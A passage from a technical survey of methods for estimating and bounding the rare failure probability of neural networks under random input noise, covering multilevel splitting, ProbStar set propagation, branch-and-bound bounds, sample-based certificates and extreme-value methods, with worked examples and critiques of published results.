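The interval also requires every replacement to be an exact, independent draw from above the current level. Guyader and colleagues call this a "very strong assumption" and acknowledge that it is impossible to satisfy in practice. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove under the same assumption, in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, that the splitting estimate is unbiased however many images the algorithm replaces at each step. With Markov-chain moves, the replacements get closer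 to exact, independent draws as the number of moves grows, but there is no general rule for how many moves are enough.

The simplest way to check the interval's assumptions is to repeat the whole run with different random seeds. With 1,000 images and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the number of replacements should average about 23,000 with a standard deviation of about 152. If 20 runs have a standard deviation of 450, the true errors are about three times as large as the interval implies. Walter applied a formal version of this check, a chi-squared test, to several examples and found that the Poisson distribution fitted well even with few images.

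The tester should also double the number of moves until the estimate stops rising. It helps to try the same settings on a linear model, where the exact probability is known, and on the real network with noise strong enough for plain sampling to work. Passing both checks doesn't prove the settings are adequate at 10⁻¹⁰, but failing either one shows they are inadequate.

All of these checks can miss a failure region that the algorithm never approaches. Suppose the margin rises steadily on one side of the clean image and reaches 0 at 6σ. On the other side it stays low and flat, and the network fails abruptly at 5.1σ. The first level keeps only images on the rising side. Every run then gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, although the true p is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The runs still agree as closely as the theory predicts.

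Gradient attacks from many starting points are a useful additional check, though they also need a gradient to follow. If an attack finds a failing image unlike any in the final splitting sample, the tester can centre an importance sampling run on it to estimate the probability of failures nearby. If that estimate is higher than the splitting estimate, splitting has missed a region of failures.

### Why the interval is not a confidence bound

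The splitting run with 1,000 images used the network about 460,000 times and gave a violation probability of at most 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same number of plain draws without a failure would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost 50,000 times higher, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the moves.

Suppose someone alters the network so that it fails abruptly on a small, scattered set of images with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, but leaves the margins of all other images unchanged. The splitting run would probably never sample one of these images, because it spends most of its time near the old boundary. Its estimate would then be 10⁻¹⁰ for both networks, although the altered one fails 10,000 times as often. The zero-failure bound of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ still holds for both.

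A report should therefore state the two results separately. If 3 million plain draws contain no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁶. The splitting estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ depends on the moves reaching every important failure region. A splitting estimate above the required limit is easier to use, because anyone can confirm the failures by running the network again on the images it found.

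At such small probabilities, p is also very sensitive to errors in the noise model, which the interval doesn't account for. With a flat boundary, p = 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a distance of 6.36σ. If the real sensor noise has a σ 5% larger than the tester assumed, p rises to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far outside the ±30% interval.

### Rare failures in simulated drives

The same methods apply to simulated drives if the tester can control the random numbers that set conditions such as the starting gaps and the behaviour of other drivers. The score can be the negative of the smallest gap to another vehicle, so it rises as the car gets closer to a collision. Splitting then keeps the drives that came closest to a collision, changes their random numbers slightly and simulates them again.

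The last-particle method can save a lot of time because each simulated drive is slow. Suppose a collision occurs in one drive in a million. Simulations of the two-segment route of Pomalapally and colleagues ran at about 2,350 drives per 15 minutes. At that speed, with 1,000 drives in the sample and 20 moves per replacement, the method needs about 276,000 simulated drives, or 29 hours, for a standard error of about 12%. Plain sampling would take about 320 days to reach the same accuracy. The work can also be split across computers, because Walter shows that the replacement counts from independent runs can be added together. Ten computers with 100 drives each would give the same accuracy in about three hours, again assuming perfect sampling.

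Importance sampling is harder to apply to whole drives because the weights multiply over time. A 30-second drive with ten random disturbances per second has 300 random numbers, and making each disturbance 10% stronger reduces the information in the sample about a hundredfold. If each of the 300 time steps has ten random numbers instead of one, the weights become as useless as they were for the images. A tester can keep the weights usable by changing only a few of the numbers, such as how hard the car in front brakes, but will then mostly find collisions caused by braking.

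Splitting also depends on a score that gives some warning of a failure. The gap to the car in front shrinks gradually before most rear-end collisions. But if the car fails to recognise a pedestrian, the earlier part of the drive may look normal, and splitting will discard that drive in favour of ones with many near misses in traffic. The tester can run splitting separately with a score for each kind of failure, although this covers only the kinds that somebody has thought of. Small changes to the random numbers must also lead to similar drives. If a slightly different starting gap changes the rest of the drive completely, the algorithm will reject most of its moves and leave the copies mostly unchanged.

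## Computing probability bounds from sets instead of samples

A set-based method can't miss a failing region the way sampling can, because it considers all the inputs at once and uses the network's weights to work out which outputs they can produce. It then adds up the probability of the inputs that lead to failure, which in principle gives a guaranteed bound on the violation probability p. Computing time grows quickly with the number of input variables or the size of the network, depending on the method.

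### Carrying a star set through a network

The networks in this section consist mostly of affine layers and ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A star set describes a set of inputs by a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are basis vectors, and linear constraints on a vector of variables α:

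$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

For the traffic sign, c would be the clean photograph, each variable in α would be the noise on one pixel value, and the constraints would keep each variable between −5 and 5.

An affine layer maps this set exactly to another star set with centre Wc + b, basis WV and the same constraints.

A ReLU receives the number z = cᵢ + vᵢ·α, where vᵢ is one row of V. The program computes the smallest and largest z that the constraints allow. If z can't be negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If z can't be positive, the program sets cᵢ and vᵢ to zero. If z can have either sign, the program splits the set in two. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one piece and leaves the rest of that piece unchanged. For the other piece, it adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and sets cᵢ and vᵢ to zero.

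After the last layer, the program has a list of pieces. Each ReLU stays either on or off throughout a piece, so the network is affine there. If the failure criterion is a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, the program can rewrite them as further constraints on α. The part of the piece that satisfies these constraints contains only failing inputs.

A ProbStar is a star set whose variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution, meaning a bell curve cut off at fixed limits. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Tran, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *StarV*, describe the verification tool they built around it. The layers change the centre, the basis and the constraints, but α still stands for the same random quantities as at the input. The probability of a failing piece is therefore the probability that the original variables satisfy its constraints. Pieces overlap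 only at their edges, which have probability zero, so the violation probability is a plain sum:

$$p = \sum_j \Pr\big(C_j\,\alpha \le d_j\big).$$

A network with m ReLUs could produce up to 2^m pieces. The actual number is usually far smaller because most combinations of on and off ReLUs are impossible, but the number of pieces is still the main limit on this method.

### An example with two inputs and one ReLU

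Take a network with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. It adds them, passes the sum z through one ReLU and outputs the result. The network fails if the output is above 3√2, or about 4.24.

The ReLU splits the inputs along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. In the negative piece the output is always zero, so no input there fails. In the positive piece the output equals x₁ + x₂, and the failing inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ > 3√2. Since (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is itself a standard Gaussian variable,

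$$p = \Pr\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2} > 3\right) = \Phi(-3) \approx 1.35 \times 10^{-3}.$$

A ProbStar program needs limits on each variable, so it can't use the whole plane. Suppose it cuts off both inputs at ±3. The remaining square contains 99.46% of the probability, leaving out 0.54%, which is four times p. Inside the square, the failing inputs form a triangle in one corner with a probability of 0.088%. The program doesn't analyze the inputs outside the square, which might all pass or all fail, so it can only guarantee that p lies between 0.088% and 0.63%.

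Whether this truncation error matters depends on the noise and on the failure probability the requirement allows. If the real disturbance has hard limits, such as the end stop of a steering rack, truncating the distribution there leaves out no probability. If the noise has no hard limits, the tester has to add the missing probability to the upper bound. In the example, a bound of 0.63% is enough to show that the network meets a requirement of 1% but not one of 0.2%, although its true p of 0.135% meets both.

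The missing probability grows with the number of inputs because a single input beyond its limit puts the whole vector outside the set. With 100 independent inputs, a cut at ±3 leaves out about 24%. With independent noise on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same cut leaves out 99.98%.

Widening the truncation range reduces the lost probability. At ±5 standard deviations, the two-input example would lose only about 10⁻⁶, and a CIFAR-10 photograph would need about ±6.3 to match that. But in a larger set, more ReLUs can receive both positive and negative numbers, so the program has to split the set more often.

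### ProbStars on a collision-avoidance network

The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Tran and colleagues computed bounds for 90 combinations of network and safety property in about 24 hours on 16 processor cores. Each combination took between 5 seconds and 2 hours.

Their tool also has an approximate mode, which drops any piece whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. A dropped piece might contain failures, so the program has to add its whole probability to the upper bound:

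$$p_{\text{found}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; p_{\text{found}} + p_{\text{dropped}} + p_{\text{outside}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{found}}$ is the total for the failing pieces that remain, and $p_{\text{outside}}$ is the probability beyond the cut. Tran and colleagues give these figures for one network and one property:

| | All pieces kept | Pieces below 10⁻⁵ dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces at the output | 376,352 | 4,874 |
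| Pieces with failures | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Lower bound on p | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Upper bound, inputs within the cut | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4% |
| Upper bound, all inputs | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Time | 21 minutes | 4 minutes |

The approximate mode was more than five times as fast, but its upper bound within the cut was almost 6,000 times the exact value. Each dropped piece had a probability below the threshold of 10⁻⁵, but there were so many that their total probability exceeded 5%. The threshold was also higher than the probability the tool was meant to find. To prove a small p this way, the threshold must be low enough to keep the total probability of the dropped pieces below the permitted limit.

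The exact mode also has a truncation problem. The tool found failures with a total probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, but truncating five inputs at ±3 standard deviations excluded 1.3% of the probability, as expected. Because the excluded inputs might all fail, the guaranteed upper bound for unbounded Gaussian noise is 1.3%.

Another result in the same table casts doubt on the exact figure. Tran and colleagues also drew 10 million random inputs, which took under 4 minutes, and report a violation probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 4 failures. If p were 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, they should have found about 91. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, and they don't comment on it. The sampling may have used a different distribution, or the difference may come from numerical error. The Gaussian probability of a many-sided region generally has no closed formula, so the program had to approximate 80,621 such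 probabilities, averaging about 10⁻¹⁰ each. Until someone resolves the difference, quoting either number in a safety argument would be unwise.

For two other properties, the networks failed on every input in the set, and the tool reported this in about 7 seconds. The largest network in the paper, the image classifier VGG16, was tested only with ordinary star sets, which show whether any input fails but not the probability of failure.

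### Following a car over time

A network that controls a car acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. StarV can analyze this loop if linear equations describe the car's motion, because applying them is another affine step. Even after 50 steps, the variables α still describe the starting conditions, so each piece links those conditions to the situations they lead to.

Tran and colleagues developed ProbStar temporal logic to express rules about such a sequence. Its basic operators are "always" and "eventually", applied over a fixed number of time steps. "The gap is always above 10 metres" requires the gap constraint at every step, so the program adds all of these constraints to a piece. "The car eventually slows down" requires the speed constraint at one or more steps, so the program lists the alternatives. It can't simply add their probabilities, because a car may be slow at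 several steps and the alternatives can therefore overlap. The exact method corrects for the overlaps, while another method requires less computation but gives only lower and upper bounds. Neither method samples whole drives, unlike statistical model checking, which counts simulated drives.

Tran and colleagues tried this on adaptive cruise control, in which a network keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. The tool gave a probability of 0.9512 that the property holds, both over 10 steps and over 50. The calculation took 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50. An earlier method, which gives a safety margin instead of a probability, took 13 seconds and 6 minutes.

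The missing 4.9% is most likely the part of the distribution that the cut left out, not the chance of violating the property. The earlier method found a positive margin for the whole set of starts, which means that every start in the set satisfies the property. Also, 0.9512 is the probability that four independent Gaussian variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means, and the starting positions and speeds of two cars would be four such variables. The result therefore supports the statement that the violation probability is between 0 and 4.9%.

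Tran and colleagues also name emergency braking as an application, but they report no probabilities for it. They report results for linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, which need no splitting because they have no ReLUs.

### One linear bound for the whole network

PROVEN bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions, without splitting. It encloses every ReLU that could be on or off between two straight lines and combines these lines layer by layer. The probability that the upper linear function exceeds the failure limit is an upper bound on p, and for Gaussian noise, computing it takes a single evaluation of Φ.

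In the two-input example, z lies between −6 and 6 on the square. The line that touches the ReLU at both ends of this range is z/2 + 3. It exceeds 3√2 when z is above 2.49, and the probability of this is 3.9%. This bound is correct but 29 times the true p, and the error usually grows with more layers.

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) wrote their own version of PROVEN, whose code isn't public, and tested whether it could determine if p is at most 5%. It averaged under 0.2 seconds in every test. For CIFAR-10 networks with 256 units per layer, it settled 97% of cases with two layers but only 50% with ten. Convolutional networks are the most common type in image recognition, and for the largest one tested, it settled 3% of cases.

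Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, gives another bound without splitting. As Tran and colleagues describe it, a 2019 method by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas starts with an ellipsoid that contains most of the Gaussian input distribution, replaces each ReLU with linear and quadratic constraints, and computes an ellipsoid that contains the corresponding outputs. If this output ellipsoid contains no failing outputs, p is at most the probability outside the input ellipsoid. This probability is the truncation error, and the method can't give a smaller bound.

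In Wang and Tsiotras's experiments, the semidefinite method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network. It finished on much smaller test networks, with 5 or 16 inputs, but could not confirm any of the 49 cases in which the requirement held.

### Cutting the input space into boxes

Branch and bound starts with a rough bound and tightens it by dividing the problem. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the input space into boxes. For each box, the algorithm computes limits on the network's output, much as PROVEN does. If the limits show that every input in the box fails, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on p. If they show that every input passes, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It splits the remaining boxes in two, starting with the most probable, and the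 bounds are valid whenever it stops.

The probability of a box is easy to compute when the inputs are independent, because it's the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its interval. The program first transforms correlated Gaussian inputs into independent ones. Boxes may extend to infinity, so there is no truncation error. The algorithm splits an infinite box at zero, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the infinite part has almost no probability left.

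In the two-input example, suppose the boxes are squares with sides of length 1. The lower bound on the failure probability is 0.007%, the total probability of the squares entirely on the failing side. The upper bound is 0.76%, the total for squares that contain any failing inputs. With sides of length ½, the bounds are 0.042% and 0.42%. Halving the sides roughly halves the gap between the bounds, but it also doubles the number of squares along the diagonal boundary. With n inputs, each halving multiplies the number of boxes along a flat boundary by about 2^(n−1), which is 16 for five inputs and impractically large for an image.

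Boetius and colleagues applied the algorithm to one ACAS Xu property, with all inputs in the region equally likely. An older tool had already computed the exact values on faster hardware:

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
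| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The bounds are useful within seconds for checking whether p is below 5%, but they tighten slowly after that. For network 4-9, 100,000 random draws would produce about 150 failures and a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.17%, well below the guaranteed 0.29% after an hour. At 1,000 draws per second, the sampling would take less than two minutes. The 0.29% bound holds without a confidence level, though not quite with the certainty of a proof, because Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the probabilities.

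They also tested how many inputs the algorithm can handle, using small networks that predict a person's income from census data. They checked whether each network gives a favourable prediction to women about as often as to men. With seven inputs the algorithm needed less than 30 minutes, and with eight it didn't finish within an hour. Network size had little effect on the running time, even with four inputs and a layer of 10,000 units, probably because the larger networks had learned equally simple boundaries.

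### Choosing better boxes

Cutting every box in the middle wastes computation where the boundary is far away. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to decide where to cut. The method draws inputs from a box, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the failure limit, and fits a regression tree to them. A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of tests such as "is x₁ above 2?", and these tests divide the box into smaller boxes. CROWN, a separate tool, then computes limits on the network's output over each smaller box. If the limits show that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, it becomes a probabilistic hull, and its probability counts towards the bounds.

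The guarantee doesn't depend on the samples. A poor sample leads to badly placed cuts and a wide gap between the bounds, but CROWN still checks every box that counts towards them. The method also works for networks without ReLUs, which ProbStars can't handle exactly. Li and colleagues say the method needs only black-box access to the network, but this is true only of the sampling step, because CROWN uses the weights.

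On nine ACAS Xu networks, the lower and upper bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after one to six minutes. ProbStars in approximate mode took longer and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. A basic form of branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the networks. This basic form always cuts the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues got their results by estimating which cut would help most, so the comparison with it is less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine test networks.

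For the network and property in the StarV table, their ProbStar run gives a violation probability of at least 0.28%, about 300 times the exact value Tran and colleagues report. The two groups may have used different input distributions or failure criteria.

The hardest test used a rocket-landing controller from the original ProbStar work, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 ReLUs. The gaps between the bounds were 8, 23, 26 and 65 percentage points in the four cases, against 36 to 83 points for ProbStars. Both methods ignored regions with a probability below 10⁻³, and finer settings would have narrowed the gaps but taken longer. A gap of 65 points barely constrains p, and this network is tiny compared with a camera classifier.

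### When the distribution itself is uncertain

All of these bounds assume that the tester knows the perturbation distribution. A probability box, or p-box, relaxes this assumption. It consists of a lower and an upper cumulative distribution curve and allows any distribution whose curve lies between them. A program can represent a p-box as a Dempster–Shafer structure, which is a list of intervals, each with a probability whose spread within the interval is left unspecified.

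In the simplest version, the program passes each interval through the network as a set. If the output set includes any failing outputs, the interval's whole probability counts towards the upper bound on p. It counts towards the lower bound only if the output set lies entirely among the failing outputs. Tran and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Goubault and Putot that refines this idea for ReLU networks. It gives guaranteed results and accepts much more general kinds of uncertainty than a ProbStar.

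In the two-input example, suppose the tester knows only that each mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and each standard deviation between 1 and 1.1. If the inputs are still independent and Gaussian, p can be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.47%. A p-box that covers all these Gaussian distributions also includes distributions with other shapes, so the range it gives for p is at least as wide.

The assumption that the inputs are independent matters even more. If both inputs are exactly standard Gaussian but always equal, p rises from 0.135% to 1.7%. If the tester knows nothing about how the inputs vary together, the best possible upper bound on p is 3.4%.

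### Splitting the ReLUs, and the return of sampling

Splitting the input space is impractical for images, but a program can still split on the ReLUs. Wang and Tsiotras's BaB-prob starts with the same kind of linear bound as PROVEN. If the bound is too loose, BaB-prob picks a ReLU that can be on or off and treats the two cases separately. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds get tighter. BaB-prob then adds up the bounds for all cases and continues with the case that has the largest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

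In the two-input example, one split reduces PROVEN's bound of 3.9% to the exact value of 0.135%. If the program splits every ReLU that can be either active or inactive within the input region, it produces the same pieces as a ProbStar calculation. But it can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to answer the question, often after a small fraction of the splits.

Wang and Tsiotras compared the methods on whether p is at most 5%, with 120 seconds for each case. The table shows how many cases each method settled, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

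| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, ten layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, largest convolutional network | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting the input region works better when there are about five inputs, and splitting the ReLUs works better when there are more. In the last row, BaB-prob settled only a third of the cases for a network with four convolutional layers of 32 channels, even though that network is small by current standards.

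The noise in these image tests was extremely faint. For CIFAR-10, 99.7% of the noise vectors had a length below 0.01. Across 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of less than 0.05 of a grey level per value, far below the noise of a real camera. With stronger noise, more ReLUs could be either on or off, so the program would need more splits.

BaB-prob also brings sampling back. Each case comes with constraints on a Gaussian vector with up to 3,072 components, and computing the probability that the vector satisfies them can take a long time. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate every such probability from 100,000 random draws. Each draw only requires checking some linear inequalities, not running the network, but the final answer is now a statistical one. They calculate its confidence level from Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes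 the variance into account:

$$\delta = \exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2V+\tfrac23\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here N is 100,000, ε is how far the estimated bound exceeds the threshold, and V is the sum of q(1 − q) over all the cases, where q is the estimated probability of each case. Splitting into more cases tightens the bounds but adds statistical error. With only one case, the estimated bound has to exceed a threshold of 95% passing inputs by about 0.3 percentage points to reach δ = 10⁻⁴. If the probability is spread over many small cases, V is larger and the required ε rises to about 1.3 points.

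Over 99.5% of the successful runs reached a stated confidence above 99.99%. The true confidence is somewhat uncertain because the formula requires the true values of q, but Wang and Tsiotras use estimates. The program also keeps running until the calculated confidence is high enough, and the formula doesn't account for this optional stopping. Neither problem is likely to matter when the bound clears the threshold by a wide margin.

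A tester who accepts a confidence level can answer this question with much less computation. A zero-failure test for p ≤ 5% with δ = 10⁻⁴ needs 180 noisy images, which take 0.18 seconds at 1,000 images per second. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage if it computed the probabilities exactly, because its result would then hold without a δ. Currently it estimates them from 100,000 draws, which would also be too coarse for much smaller limits, since that many draws will usually miss a case with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

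## Inferring the range of outputs from a sample

BaB-prob works from the network's weights but needs random draws to finish the calculation. Other methods start with random draws, record the network's numerical outputs as well as whether each run failed, and use them to infer limits that nearly all outputs fall within.

### The largest of N outputs

Suppose a network computes a steering angle from a camera image. A tester runs it on 2,995 noisy copies of one frame, and the largest angle is 2.1°. The tester can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of noisy copies produce a larger angle.

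To see why, let q be the angle that a share ε of all noisy copies exceed. The largest of N outputs stays at or below q only if all N do, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise the largest output is above q, and fewer than ε of the copies exceed it. The confidence level is therefore

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the same sample size as the zero-failure rule. For a classifier the two tests coincide, because no sampled copy has failed if the largest margin s in the sample is negative. The numerical version also shows how rarely copies come close to failing. If the largest margin is −1.2, the same draws show that at most 0.1% of copies come closer to failing than that, and the tester doesn't have to choose −1.2 in advance. But the result does not limit how large the outputs of the remaining 0.1% can be. In the steering example, they might be 2.2° or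 40°.

A range with two ends needs more draws, because either end can be wrong. The tester needs about 4,740 draws to be 95% confident that the smallest and largest sampled outputs enclose 99.9% of the distribution, as many as for a test that allows one failure. With 2,995 draws, the confidence is only 80%.

### A certificate from the smallest lead

Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi reach the same idea through scenario optimisation, which replaces a probabilistic constraint with one ordinary constraint per sample. In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, they look for a minimum lead that the correct class keeps over a rival class in all but a share ε of noisy copies of the input. The solution to the sampled problem is the smallest lead in the sample. If it isn't negative, they certify the network against that rival.

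They used the certificate, with δ = 10⁻⁵, to search for the largest noise radius at which p stays below 0.1%. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units, the average radius was 0.569, compared with 0.013 for PROVEN. Most of this difference comes from PROVEN's loose linear enclosure of a deep network. On linear classifiers, where the enclosure is exact, the sampled radius was only about 1.6 times PROVEN's.

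The certificates cover one randomly chosen rival class per image, so a copy misread as any other class doesn't count as a failure. The radius search also repeats the test with fresh samples without dividing δ among the steps. Both problems are easy to fix. Using the lead over the highest-scoring wrong class covers all rivals with the same draws, and 20 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵ have a total error probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method assumes only independent draws from the stated distribution, so the certificate is valid for that distribution even if the real noise follows a different one.

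### Finding where the network is safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to many small boxes of inputs. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 inputs from a box and runs the network on them. The tool labels the box safe if every output is acceptable and unsafe if every output is a violation. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both halves, down to a minimum size.

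For one network with two inputs, the tool found 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the region in 0.4 seconds. An exact method took 234 minutes to find that 79.1% of the region was safe. On an ACAS Xu network, the tool took 27 seconds and labelled 97.5% of the region safe, while a million plain random samples gave an estimate of 99.3% in under a second. Plain random sampling is better for estimating p, but the boxes show where the violations are, which helps engineers retrain the network.

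A "safe" box may still contain violations in up to 0.5% of its volume. The stated confidence of 99.9% applies to all the returned boxes together. Strictly, the calculation should count every box the tool tested, because any of them could have passed by luck. This makes little difference here, since a box with more than 0.5% violations passes 3,500 draws with probability at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The total error probability would stay below 0.1% even after 40,000 tests.

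A second guarantee, about how much of the safe region the tool finds, does not apply to the published runs. It requires every box to fill more than 0.5% of the region, so there can be fewer than 200 boxes, but the four runs that needed splitting returned between 251 and 2,462 safe boxes. Even so, the safe shares the tool found were at most 4.2% below the reference values.

The labels describe volume, so they give probabilities only for uniformly distributed inputs. If real inputs cluster in one corner of a box labelled safe, most of them could violate the property. Like other methods that divide the input space, ε-ProVe is impractical for images.

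### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

CROWN and similar verifiers draw straight lines around each ReLU, and these lines are loose if the ReLU can receive a wide range of numbers. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) estimate these ranges by sampling. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs up to 350,000 random inputs through the network and records the smallest and largest number that each ReLU receives. The verifier uses these narrower ranges to draw its lines, then computes bounds over all inputs in the region as usual.

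A sampled range is almost always too narrow, because some unsampled input will go further. PT-LiRPA widens it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest numbers a ReLU received, the new lower end is

$$Y_1-\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-\rho)^{-a}-1},$$

where ρ is the permitted chance of error at this end and a describes how quickly values thin out towards the minimum. The method estimates a from the sample and corrects the upper end in the same way.

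The method settled every question in these three sets from the verification competition:

| Questions | Ordinary verifier | With sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45) | 42 robust, 0 undecided, 26 seconds | 42 robust, 0 undecided, 16 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting (72) | 69 robust, 2 undecided, 26 minutes | 71 robust, 0 undecided, 7 minutes |
| TinyImageNet (24) | 15 robust, 6 undecided, 24 minutes | 21 robust, 0 undecided, 7 minutes |

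The eight additional "robust" answers may be right, but no exact result exists to check them against. In other tests, PT-LiRPA certified noise radii up to 3.6 times those of CROWN. Randomized smoothing, an older method that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, certified a larger radius on one of seven networks.

### What the 99% covers

PT-LiRPA's stated confidence applies to the claim that no input in the whole region fails, which is much stronger than an upper bound on p. For m neurons, this confidence is at least 1 − 2mρ. The formula subtracts the permitted error ρ for each end of every neuron's range and remains valid if the errors are related, so in principle it accounts for errors at many neurons and layers.

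In the experiment that measured the size of the corrections, Marzari and colleagues claimed 99% confidence, but their setting of ρ = 0.01 does not support it. With 1,024 neurons, the formula 1 − 2mρ gives about −19.5, which guarantees nothing. Reaching 99% would require ρ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶, which would make the corrections about 2,000 times as large. At ρ = 0.01 they already averaged 8.8% of the smallest observed value on one such network, so the widened ranges would probably be looser than the verifier's own. The later experiments supposedly met the 99% condition, but the paper doesn't explain how the ranges stayed narrow.

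The formula also accounts for error in only one set of ranges. When the verifier splits a region, PT-LiRPA samples new ranges for each part, and each new set is another chance for error. Searching for the largest safe radius also requires multiple sets. For ten images on one network, the search computed 253.

The exponent in the correction formula appears to be wrong. If the share of inputs within a distance x of the minimum grows like x^a, the exponent should be −1/a, not −a. As printed, the correction reaches the true minimum with probability (1 − ρ)^(a²), which is 37% instead of 99% for ρ = 0.01 and a = 10. Even with the right exponent, the theory applies only to very large samples. If a neuron adds up 784 independent, equally weighted pixel changes, its extremes lie about 48 standard deviations from the mean, but the largest of 350,000 draws lies only about 4.7 standard deviations away.

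Even after correction, the sample range can miss some possible outputs. In the paper's example, a network with two inputs, the corrected range ends at 18.83, but the exact maximum is 18.89. The full method is safer because the verifier's final step covers every input. The method's output range contained the exact range in this example and for all ten outputs of a digit classifier.

If the extreme-value assumption fails, the order-statistic guarantee still holds. With 350,000 draws per neuron and 1,024 neurons, it gives an upper bound on p of about 4% with 99% confidence. About 110 plain draws without a failure would give the same bound.

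### Fitting a normal curve to the scores

RoMA, a method Natan Levy and Guy Katz published in 2021, estimates p by fitting a normal distribution to confidence scores. For each noisy copy of an image, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. If necessary, it transforms these scores to make them look more normal before fitting the distribution. The estimate of p is the share of the fitted distribution above a chosen threshold, so a thousand runs can produce an estimate of one in a million.

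The estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a range where the sample may contain no scores. Suppose 99% of the scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the other 1% follow a normal curve with the same centre that is three times as wide, and the network fails when a score is at least 5 above the mean. A single normal curve with the correct overall mean and variance gives p ≈ 0.000075%, but the true value is about 0.048%, more than 600 times higher. A sample of 1,000 scores has a 62% chance of containing no failures. A normality test can reject a badly fitting curve, but it can't confirm the shape of a tail that the sample doesn't reach. If the normal assumption doesn't hold, the tester can still count failures in the same 1,000 runs, and if there are none, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.3%.

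### CLEVER and the steepest slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use extreme value theory to estimate a distance instead of a probability. If the correct class leads by 2.8 and this lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, the nearest failing image is at least 0.7 away. In general, within the region where the slope limits hold, the distance is at least

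$$\min_{j\neq c}\frac{z_c(x_0)-z_j(x_0)}{L_j},$$

where x₀ is the clean image and L_j is the steepest slope of the lead over class j. This bound is correct if L_j is. Computing L_j exactly is impractical for a large network, so their score, CLEVER, estimates it. The method computes slopes at random points near the image, takes the largest in each of many batches and fits an extreme-value distribution to them. The upper end of the fitted distribution serves as L_j. The scores broadly agreed with the distances that strong attacks needed on several large image classifiers.

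Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. His example adds a layer that rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 1/255. The output then stays constant between steps, so the slope is zero at almost every point and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. But rounding hardly changes an image, so attacks that worked before should still work. CLEVER's estimate can therefore exceed the distance to a failing image that the tester already has. Goodfellow argues this from the construction and doesn't report a measured score.

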